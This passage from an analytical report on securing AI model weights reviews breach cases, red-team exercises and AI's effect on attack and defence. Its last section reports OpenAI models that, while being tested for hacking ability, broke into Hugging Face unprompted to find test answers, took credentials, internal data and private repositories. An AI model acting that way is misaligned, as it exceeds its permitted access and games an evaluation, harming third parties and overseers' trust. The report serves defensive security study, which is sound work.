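The State Department's discovery is the best-documented of the four. On 15 June 2023, its security team saw something odd in how programs were reading its mailboxes, and the next day a rule the team had written raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the same rule had produced false alarms before. The team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft that day.

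This took more than luck, because State had paid extra for a detailed log that few, if any, of the other victims had, and had based its rules on three years' experience of suspicious mailbox access. The Board heard that few organisations analysed that log in detail even when they had it. Lindh's complaint that most companies can't do what the intruder's dilemma requires also applies to most of these victims.

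The intruders had got into 22 organisations, and the State Department was the first to notice. If each organisation independently had a 1 in 22 chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice was about 64%. The SolarWinds breach was similar. FireEye, a security company and one of many victims, exposed the breach, which helped all the others.

Spies who attack many organisations at once give defenders many chances to notice, and the most alert victim can warn the others. An attacker who wants one company's weights may have only one victim. The company's cloud providers might notice something, but otherwise the company has to detect the intrusion itself, as the State Department did.

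Microsoft's response also took time. It first assumed that the intruders had used ordinary stolen logins or compromised devices, and didn't recognise the real cause until 26 June. According to the Board's timeline, Microsoft disabled the intruders' access on 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with that date. Either way, they had at least eight more days of access after State's warning. Microsoft initially told the Commerce Department that the group had taken the department's data on 21 June, five days after State raised the alarm, but later records showed that the group had first reached the data on 6 June.

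The Russian intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email also continued after it was discovered. Nearly two months after disclosing it, the company announced that the intruders had reached source code and internal systems as well.

### The theft nobody saw

The Chinese group got into the mailboxes with a stolen signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a login is genuine. Because of a separate flaw in Microsoft's software, this one key could open essentially any mailbox in its cloud email service. This was a common-cause failure, since organisations with separate security teams all depended on the same key.

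Microsoft never noticed the theft of the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, and nine months after the discovery it still couldn't say how or when the group had obtained the key. The company suspected a link to an intrusion by the same group between April and August 2021, but had no direct evidence. If the suspicion is right, the group held the key for roughly two years before anyone found out.

Stealing a key is more like stealing weights than stealing email is, because a single copy gives the thief everything. Microsoft learned of this theft because the group had to use the key on Microsoft's own systems, where its activity left records. A thief who runs stolen weights on their own computers leaves no such records with the AI company, so the company may have to rely on detecting the act of copying.

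Microsoft lacked the records needed to reconstruct the theft. It had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed. The company stopped replacing old keys of this kind in 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a large outage, and it had no automatic warning about their age. Retiring the key on time would have prevented its use in 2023, even if the group had already stolen it.

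The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It had more than hindsight to go on, because it compared Microsoft with other large cloud providers and found that they already had controls that could have blocked or detected the intrusion. This supports the narrower version of the defender's dilemma, in which a state can probably get in somewhere but its success depends on the defences inside. The comparison doesn't show that the other providers would have withstood every attack the same group might have tried.

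The Board's account also shows that Google and Microsoft learned differently from the group's attacks. Researchers have followed the group for over 20 years and have linked it to the 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google redesigned its login system after that campaign. The Board found that Microsoft had not done enough to update its older systems, even though the group's interest in logins and keys was well known by then. When Microsoft finally disabled the key, the group almost immediately began trying to get back into the same mailboxes.

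### Insiders start near the end

Kill-chain defense is hardest against insiders, because their legitimate access lets them skip the early stages of an attack and can make the later stages look like ordinary work.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The material described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, and included chip designs, but the case did not concern model weights.

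Google had an early warning but didn't pursue it far enough. According to the 2024 indictment, it noticed Ding copying more files in early December 2023, but he told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. Later that month, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. It then searched his past activity and found the main thefts, about eight months after they ended.

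A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts and kept the others, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports the fine as $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports it as $2,500.

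The American government still treats the case as a matter of foreign policy. In October 2026, it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

After Chhabria's ruling, the case reveals little about what a state can do, but it is still strong evidence that an insider may need little preparation or help. Chhabria described the theft shown at trial as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding took documents from one of the world's largest technology companies for almost a year. A better-prepared thief with professional help would presumably have been harder to catch.

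A CIA employee took a collection of the agency's hacking tools, later called Vault 7, and gave it to WikiLeaks. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls this the largest data loss in the agency's history. The CIA found out about a year after the theft, when WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had the tools. The system that held them didn't monitor user activity and kept poor records, according to passages of the report quoted by TechTarget.

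The employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, according to Roll Call's *CIA suffered historic data loss from lax cybersecurity, report says* (2020). The higher estimate is about 190 times the lower one, so the CIA had only a vague idea of how much it had lost. It would also equal 34 copies of a one-terabyte weight file. A model's size therefore offers little protection against an insider on an unmonitored network.

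In the formula for the intruder's dilemma, a system without monitoring has a detection rate of zero, so adding stages doesn't make a thief more likely to be caught. The Vault 7 leak shows that even a spy agency can run a system without monitoring, but not that insiders would succeed in stealing weights from a company that monitors every attempt to read them and requires a second person's approval.

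Google discovered its main theft because Ding looked for investors, and the CIA discovered its main theft because WikiLeaks published the stolen tools. Neither noticed the theft on its own network. A spy who quietly hands material to a government doesn't need to seek investors or publish anything. The CIA's task force wrote that if a state had taken the tools and not published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

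### Hiring former spies

A state that wants to recruit an insider has to find a suitable employee, make contact and win the person over. These steps restore some of the attack stages that an insider's access removes, but they happen in bars, at conferences and on dating apps, where network sensors can't detect them. AI companies have started hiring people who know how to watch for this kind of recruitment.

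*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports hiring figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs workforce data. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia had hired 16. Most salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000.

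*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), an account of a Financial Times investigation, reports that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, in which staff watch their own colleagues. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. In its filing to go public, Anthropic warned that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they join.

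These figures measure effort rather than results. No company has said how many recruitment attempts its new staff have stopped or missed. Hiring also takes time to help, because investigators have to learn what normal behaviour looks like at a company that is changing fast.

Some evidence suggests that alert employees can help. An engineer in Google's AI division reported a stranger who had approached him at a gym, and the company later told him she was probably a spy, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected attempts to entrap staff through romance had nearly doubled in a year. The increase could reflect more attempts, better reporting or both.

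Official figures have the same problem. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency collects reports of suspicious contacts from American defence contractors and universities that do classified work. According to its 2026 report, the number of these reports fell by about 30%, from 32,000 to 22,000, while the number of incidents in which the agency identified a foreign attempt to get sensitive information or technology rose from 2,700 to 2,900. The fall in reports alone would have suggested that the threat was shrinking.

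Companies may also get less help than they need from the government. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The Trump administration has disbanded a strike force that prosecuted technology theft, although the president told agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to help willing AI companies vet their staff.

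Counterintelligence works best against employees whom a foreign service has to approach. It has fewer chances to stop an employee who decides alone to steal and looks for a buyer later. Limiting access helps in both cases. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access after an alleged attempt to bug an OpenAI conference room.

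### Secrets that seem to last for decades

Some governments appear to have kept valuable secrets for a long time, which suggests that determined states don't always get what they want. During the Second World War, Britain read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. Thousands of people worked on the project at Bletchley Park, but the public learned of it only in the 1970s.

Germany didn't find out during the war that the Allies were reading its coded messages. The Allies could check this afterwards by questioning German codebreakers and reading captured files, an opportunity that defenders almost never get. But the Soviet Union, then Britain's ally, had an agent at Bletchley Park, John Cairncross, who passed it decoded messages. Whether a secret has been kept therefore depends on whom its owner wanted to keep it from.

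A secret can also stay hidden from the public long after an adversary has learned it. The United States began working on intercepted Soviet messages in 1943, in a programme later called Venona, and published the results only in 1995. Soviet intelligence had learned of the work from its own agents by the late 1940s, more than four decades before that publication.

Other secrets are kept but lose their value. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and the agency kept the work secret until 1997. Researchers in the United States independently published the same idea in 1976. Well-guarded weights can also lose their value if a rival develops a comparable model.

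The record includes only discovered thefts, so a secret stolen without detection looks the same as one that was never stolen. Suppose thieves steal 40 of every 100 secrets, and the owners discover only a quarter of the thefts. The owners then know of ten thefts and believe the other 90 secrets are safe, but 30 of those have also been stolen. If an owner has found no sign of theft, the chance that the secret has been stolen is still 33%, not much below the 40% for secrets in general. If owners discovered nine-tenths of the thefts, that chance would fall to about 6%.

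An AI company that has never found a theft of its weights has little evidence that none occurred, unless it would probably have noticed one. Pessimists also can't use secrets with no known theft to show that states always win, because an undetected theft and a successful defence leave the same public record.

### How far these cases resemble an AI company

Email is valuable in small pieces, unlike a weight file. The intruders in the State Department's mailboxes gained something from the first message they read, so the department could only limit the damage.

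The volumes also differ. If the 60,000 stolen emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, they totaled about 6 gigabytes. A one-terabyte weight file is more than 160 times as large.

The larger size of model weights helps the defender only if detection and response are fast. The Chinese group first reached the mailboxes on 15 May, as far as Microsoft knows, and lost its access 40 days later. At an egress limit of 1 megabyte per second, a thief could send out about 3.5 terabytes in that time. The State Department's successful discovery would have come too late to protect a terabyte of weights, unless the thief had needed most of the 40 days to reach them.

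Microsoft's old systems also gave the intruders an opening that a younger company might avoid. Microsoft designed the login system involved in the 2023 theft more than 20 years ago and has to support over a billion customers. An AI company can build the systems around its weights from scratch, for far fewer users. But if it runs its models partly on Microsoft's cloud, as Anthropic does, it is still exposed to some of Microsoft's problems. The Board warned that an attacker who compromises a cloud provider can quickly get into position to compromise the provider's customers.

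The insider cases are closer to an AI company's situation. Ding worked on AI systems at a company that develops frontier models, and the CIA had vetted its employee for secret work more thoroughly than most private employers can. Both had reasons to use some of the material they stole, so denying them all access would have prevented the thefts but also stopped their work. An AI company can restrict access more easily because few of its employees need to read the weights.

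## What red-team exercises show

In a red-team exercise, an organisation authorises testers to attack it and record everything they do. The organisation can then compare that record with what its defenders noticed to find what they missed. Breach statistics leave this out because they cover only the attacks that someone noticed. A red team pursues a goal, such as reaching a particular server, and measures how far it gets, how long that takes and whether anyone stops it, whereas an ordinary security scan lists flaws.

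### How the rules shape the result

The organisation being tested decides which systems the testers may attack, and a real thief doesn't have to respect those restrictions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether American weapons and military networks work under realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says one limitation of its tests was that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testers.

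Time matters at least as much. DOT&E funded longer operations in 2021 and explained that they give testers a chance to find weaknesses that exercises of one to two weeks might miss. Suppose an undetected team has a 1% chance each day of finding a usable path to the weights. Its chance of finding one is 13% over two weeks, 60% over three months and more than 99% over two years. A company that passes a two-week test therefore still knows little about whether it could withstand a two-year campaign.

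Some red teams start outside the network and others start with a foothold inside. In the earlier example of 20 routes, an attacker had a 64% chance of finding a way in and then a 20% chance of reaching the weights, or about 13% overall. A test that starts inside measures the 20%, while one that starts outside measures the 13% but doesn't test the inner defences if the team never gets in.

The result also depends on who knows about the test. Defenders who expect one watch more closely than usual, so organisations normally tell only a few "trusted agents". When the defenders find something suspicious, the trusted agents can ask the testers whether they caused it. The number of such questions is a rough measure of how much the defenders noticed.

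Testers have some advantages over real spies. They don't risk arrest or a diplomatic crisis, and they lose only time if they are discovered, so they can take chances that a spy would avoid. Trusted agents may also tell them which systems matter most. But testers can't bribe or blackmail employees, seldom have a stockpile of zero-days, and usually have months rather than years. A three-month test is closer in length to an OC3 operation than to an OC4 or OC5 one.

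The Pentagon has had trouble making its red teams as capable as advanced real attackers. Executive Gov reported in 2019 that DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, had found the teams less capable than those attackers. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers 49 assessments in fiscal year 2022, said shortages of staff and resources still limited the teams' ability to imitate states. A year later, DOT&E again asked for more red-team resources. A capable state could probably succeed where a red team does, but a red team's failure is much weaker evidence that a state would fail.

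### Three American tests

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American government networks and critical infrastructure, has published unusually detailed accounts of three tests without naming the organisations. CISA (2023) describes a 2022 test of a large infrastructure organisation, called operator A here. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, November 2024) covers a test of another, operator B. A July 2024 CISA advisory covers a test of a large civilian federal agency, in which the testers imitated a state-backed attacker and gave the defenders no notice.

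| | Operator A | Operator B | Federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months | About three months | Five months in secret, then three working with the defenders |
| How far the team got | Computers next to two sensitive systems, but neither system itself | Several sensitive systems, but not the network with the industrial equipment | Some of the most sensitive servers, and a partner organisation's network |
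| What the defenders noticed | Nothing while the team was hiding | Much of the activity in one part of the network, after a warning from CISA | Scattered signs that never added up to an investigation by the security centre |
| Response | None while the team was hiding | Cut the team back to four machines | Administrators looked into odd traffic on their own |

All three teams got in, though not always easily. At operator A, the testers found no easy opening among more than three million internet addresses, so they tried tricking employees, and two of the first seven they approached fell for it. At operator B, tricking employees failed, but the team found an opening that an earlier outside security test had probably left. Both cases illustrate the defender's dilemma, because the attackers found a second way in when the first failed.

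Once inside, each team took control of the central login system. CISA says this is normal in its tests, and that few defenders can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively. An attacker who did the same at an AI company could defeat several controls at once, since about four of Anthropic's ten listed controls probably depend on the login system.

Controlling the login system didn't always get the testers into the sensitive systems. Operator A kept its sensitive systems on separate networks, and a request for a second proof of identity blocked the team from one system. The team had a plan for reaching the other that seemed workable, but ran out of time. At the federal agency, the sensitive servers that the team reached had no noticeable extra protection. This contrast fits the narrower version of the defender's dilemma, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the team at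 the agency had two more months to work in secret.

The three tests also do not provide a success rate, because both operators had asked for a test and CISA publishes only some of its results. Operator A had what CISA considered a mature security programme, which makes it more worrying that the operator noticed nothing.

### Unrecorded, unread and too late

After the secret phase at operator A, the testers staged 13 events meant to provoke a reaction. Ten drew no reaction, including the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. In the other three, the defenders isolated a machine that was collecting information about the network, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack.

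The defenders reacted to three of 13 events, a rate of 23%, which is close to the 25% per stage used earlier to illustrate the intruder's dilemma. But the red team made these events conspicuous on purpose, so the rate for a careful intruder should be lower. CISA also lists ten risky actions from the secret phase that the defenders could have noticed, and they noticed none. If they had an independent 25% chance of noticing each action, they would have missed all ten only about 6% of the time. Either the true rate was much lower or the misses had a common cause. CISA's main criticism, that operator A monitored its machines and network too little, fits both explanations.

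Sometimes the evidence was missing. Operator B had no monitoring software on some old machines, and the team stayed on them undetected throughout the test. The federal agency kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days and had lost others to hardware failures. If a spy had stayed for four months, the record of the break-in could have been gone by then.

In other cases, the sensors worked but staff didn't follow up. The federal agency's security software quarantined several of the team's tools, including the file that began one of the break-ins, but staff didn't always read its alerts as part of their daily routine. At operator B, nobody read the alert about the blocked attempt to trick an employee. Somebody had also switched off an alert meant to flag new administrator accounts, which worked when the organisation turned it back on and the team repeated the action.

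The agency's system administrators noticed strange traffic and spent weeks investigating it. They never told the security centre, which was still unaware of the team when CISA revealed the test after five months. The testers could see the administrators at work and moved elsewhere. Some staff also discussed live investigations using accounts on the compromised network. CISA advises investigating from separate systems that an intruder can't watch, for much the same reason that Weaver favoured one-way monitoring.

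Operator B's handling of a mock theft shows how much the size of the stolen file matters. The team's first attempt to send out a gigabyte was blocked, probably by a filter on outgoing traffic. The second succeeded, and the defenders cut off the machine hours later. A gigabyte takes about 17 minutes to send at 1 megabyte per second, so that response was far too late. At that speed, a response within hours would have saved nearly all of a terabyte file.

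That advantage disappears if nobody notices the transfer. At the federal agency, a fault in one of the team's tools caused 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and no alarm went off. Over five hours, that averages about 0.44 megabytes per second, less than half the limit in the example. At that rate, a terabyte would take 26 days, and the team was in the network for months. A company with an egress limit therefore also needs an alarm for unusual transfers that stay below it.

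Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Better sensors would have helped on operator B's old machines, but at the federal agency they would only have added more unread alerts.

### What worked for the defenders

Operator B came closest to removing a red team from its network. Its defenders began searching the network after CISA told the operator about the opening the testers had used. They declared an incident a week later, and over several weeks they removed the testers from all but four machines. The testers spent much of their time rebuilding their access but still reached some of the sensitive systems. The two sides then agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the testers to let the test continue, which leaves unknown whether the defenders would have removed them completely.

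Even this partial success came from a hunt that began with a warning a real spy wouldn't have given, so it is better evidence about response than about detection. To counter the team fully, the defenders would also have had to shut down a server that hundreds of other systems depended on. An AI company might face a similar choice if it had to take its model servers offline during a working day.

Simple precautions helped a lot elsewhere. The testers cracked none of the passwords they took from 610 automated accounts at operator A, or from 115 at operator B. CISA credits the strong passwords at operator A with slowing the team early on. At the federal agency, by contrast, weak and forgotten passwords gave the testers several of their openings.

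Operator B also benefited from having two security products on its employees' computers. The red team had learned about one in advance and prepared for it, but the other stopped the attack. This is a small example of why RAND asks for independent layers of defense, and of the value of not revealing every control.

By 2022, the American military had begun to introduce "zero trust", a design in which systems check every request, even one from inside the network. DOT&E concluded from its 49 assessments that year that even a partial version could improve protection if well-trained, experienced defenders ran it. The defenders matter because many of the failures in CISA's tests involved alerts that nobody read.

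Repeated testing can give false comfort, though, if the testers always use familiar methods. The federal agency's defenders were used to catching their own internal red team, but CISA's methods got past nearly all of their detection rules. The defenders improved once they worked with CISA's testers, who withheld details of what they had done so that the agency had to develop its own means of detection. Response times fell, and the defenders found activity they had missed. The agency also removed more than 30% of its automated accounts as unnecessary.

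### Weapons and banks

The Pentagon's latest figures are less directly relevant to weight security than CISA's cases. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, judged whether 12 weapon systems could survive the threats they would face in combat. Six passed, two passed partially and four failed, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, only 30% had passed. The rise to 50% may be due to chance, because with a sample of 12 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. The assessments also cover physical attack, so a pass is only weak evidence of how a system would hold up against hackers.

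Banks are a closer comparison, since they are rich, heavily regulated and used to being targets. British regulators require the most important financial firms to undergo CBEST tests, in which testers imitate real attackers on the firms' live systems (American Banker, *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*). The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 of these tests. The testers most often imitated capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders.

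Across the 13 tests, the testers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per test. This total is weak evidence of poor defences, because it excludes failed attempts and a single intrusion involves many tactics. A firm that caught the testers just before they reached their target could still have contributed dozens. The regulators' findings on detection are more useful. Firms with poorly tuned monitoring were less able to spot the attacks early, and the weaknesses included poor detection of data on its way out, the stage that an egress limit is meant to slow.

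The firms had also rated their own threat intelligence, the collection and use of information about likely attackers, and on average they exceeded their targets. This suggests that they find it easier to identify likely attackers than to detect an attack. CBEST examines attack and defence separately. Its findings come from an assessment of detection and response as well as from the attacks themselves, according to the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023).

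The European Central Bank's framework for such tests, TIBER-EU, has a similar design. Testers build their scenarios from intelligence about real attackers, only a small group at the firm knows about the test, and the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The detailed results go to the firm and its supervisors, so TIBER-EU is more useful to AI companies as a model for running a test than as evidence of how often defenders win.

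### What a test of weight security would have to report

AI companies have said more about their controls and plans than about how those controls perform under attack. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, for example, called for independent testing by expert red-teamers as part of its security standard for more dangerous models. Outsiders can't infer from that commitment, or from the company's list of ten controls, how far the testers got. Companies may have good results that they keep private, but the public debate can't be settled with results that outsiders can't examine.

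A convincing report wouldn't need to reveal any method of attack. CISA's advisories contain far more technical detail than an outsider would need to judge whether the defence worked. The essential points are:

- who the testers were imitating, how many there were (people, AI agents or both), and how long they had
- where they started, including at least one test from the position of an employee who can read the weights
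- what was off-limits, and who at the company knew
- when the defenders first recorded a sign of the intrusion, when a person read it, and when the team lost its access
- how much of a harmless stand-in file, as large as the real weights, had left by then
- how many tests the company ran, including those it would rather forget, and whether repeated tests confirmed the repairs.

The times matter more than the final score because a company can run only a few full tests. If the testers fail to steal the stand-in file in three out of three independent tests, their true success rate could still be as high as 63%, since a rate that high would produce three failures 5% of the time. After ten straight failures, the same upper bound is 26%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 straight failures, which is more three-month exercises than any company will run. But each exercise contains many separate chances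 to detect the team. If a company reports all of them, outsiders can estimate its detection rate and response time much better, and those are the two quantities in the staged formula that it most needs to get right.

Someone other than the company should choose which test results to publish, since a company that publishes only its best result can make almost any defence look good. CISA protected the organisations it tested by leaving out their names and waiting months before publishing. Delay would work for AI companies too, because it would give them time to fix the weaknesses found. Anonymity would be harder, because only a handful of companies have frontier weights.

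## Whether AI shifts the balance between attack and defence

Breach records and red-team exercises mostly involve human intruders and human defenders, but AI now does some of the work on both sides. It can change what an attempt costs, how many unknown flaws each side finds, and how fast an intruder gets from the first foothold to the goal. It can also change how much of the evidence defenders review and how quickly they repair flaws. For a company protecting one very large file, some of these changes matter more than others.

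### Cheaper attempts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described how spies, criminals and activists had used its Claude models since December 2025. One case was a Russian espionage operation that matches public reports on Midnight Blizzard, the group that broke into Microsoft's corporate email. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators used AI at every stage, including to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

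When a security product recognised one of the group's tools, AI agents rebuilt the tool with little human help. This weakens the argument by Hutchins and colleagues that repeated attempts hurt attackers, because recognising a tool helps the defender less if the attacker can easily replace it. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", the burden has moved back onto defenders. Controls that don't depend on recognising a tool should suffer less, because a thief with new software still has to reach the weights and send out a terabyte of data.

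Anthropic also found individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This makes RAND's attacker classes harder to apply, because they grade operations partly by staff and budget. One person with a good AI system may now manage something close to an OC3 operation. AI probably changes the top classes less, because their operations also rely on bribed employees, compromised suppliers and years of preparation.

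If AI makes attacks cheaper, an attacker can make more attempts on the same budget. Suppose an attacker has $30 million, and each campaign costs $10 million and succeeds 10% of the time. Three campaigns give a 27% chance of at least one theft. If AI cuts the cost of a campaign to $1 million, the attacker can run 30, and the chance rises to 96%. A defender with eight independent stages of detection could offset this and bring the chance back to 27% by raising the detection rate at each stage from 25% to about 43%. This assumes that no shared failure defeats all eight stages.

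Anthropic picked its most notable cases and can see only what people do with its own models. It found no one using Mythos or Fable, its most capable models, which have extra safeguards, for malicious hacking. That could mean either that the safeguards work or that the most careful users escaped notice.

### From the first foothold to the goal

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the accounts' activity to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and gave each account a risk score. The score measures how worrying the AI's help was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though the authors accept that better detection may explain part of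 the rise.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used AI to develop tools, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole group, but part of that gap exists because the scoring gives extra weight to activities like lateral movement.

On these figures, AI mostly helped attackers get in. The September cases are more worrying for the inner defences. In one, criminals went from first access to bulk theft in hours. In another, they went from a single stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Criminals also took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, so a weight file's size alone would not have stopped them.

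The UK's AI Security Institute uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges from beginning to end. This result shows that one model can link all the stages of an attack, but not how often it could do so unnoticed on a live network whose defenders respond. Anthropic initially gave the model only to selected organisations because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards against misuse.

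Keeping such models from the public delays attackers only briefly. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported in August that the institute had found the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's monitoring, to be four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A state with its own AI industry doesn't have to wait for an open-weight release, because it can develop its own models.

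### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The same ability helps defenders find flaws in their own software. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them serious (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

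Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that the makers of important software could search it for flaws before attackers had equally good models. About 50 partners joined at first. Within weeks, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws they classed as high or critical severity, and several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

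Repairs have not kept up. The clearest figures cover open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays the numbers of vulnerabilities reported and patched for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
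| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if the reports stopped.

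That is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, and some of those will be false positives that need no repair. Anthropic also thinks it misses some fixes because maintainers don't announce them. But some maintainers have asked the company to slow down, which suggests the shortage of people is real.

Critics doubt the figures. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Anthropic's dashboard shows much faster progress, from 421 patched flaws in early September to 629 in November. Part of the difference may be because Anthropic adds a flaw's details to the ledger only after a disclosure period. However, Garrity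 (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, concluded that the records don't reconcile.

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings casts more doubt on the headline numbers. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers classed only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own ledger.

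In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier also found something "fishy" in the data and denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right about Mythos, slow repair is more dangerous than Anthropic suggests, because attackers could find many of the same flaws without it.

Companies patch their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own software. The comparison with three a day is rough, since many companies were working at once and their flaws may have been easier to fix. But a thirtyfold difference suggests that much of the delay comes from having to persuade somebody else and wait for them.

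### Who noticed the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to do this.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the whole attack from 9 to 13 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and that the company shut them out two days later. OpenAI later established that the models took less than 13 hours to get from a foothold on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.

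Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI system it uses to sort security alerts connected the signals that exposed the intruder. AI agents then worked through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, which the company says would usually take days.

Two days is much quicker than Mandiant's median of 14, but still too slow to prevent losses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models had run their own code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which presumably wasn't always the case before.

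Whether defenders can respond before a thief has taken an entire weight file depends partly on the egress limit. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief can send out about 173 gigabytes in two days, roughly a sixth of a one-terabyte file. Without a limit, the thief could take the whole file within hours.

The models were also noisy. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini. If each action had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving them away, and the chances were independent, the defenders would have had an 83% chance of noticing at least one. An AI intruder that tries thousands of paths therefore gives defenders thousands of chances to detect it, as the intruder's dilemma predicts, though a patient state would presumably run a quieter operation. The security training organisation SANS adds that such an intruder doesn't pause or tire and leaves partly invented evidence, which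 makes the investigation harder.

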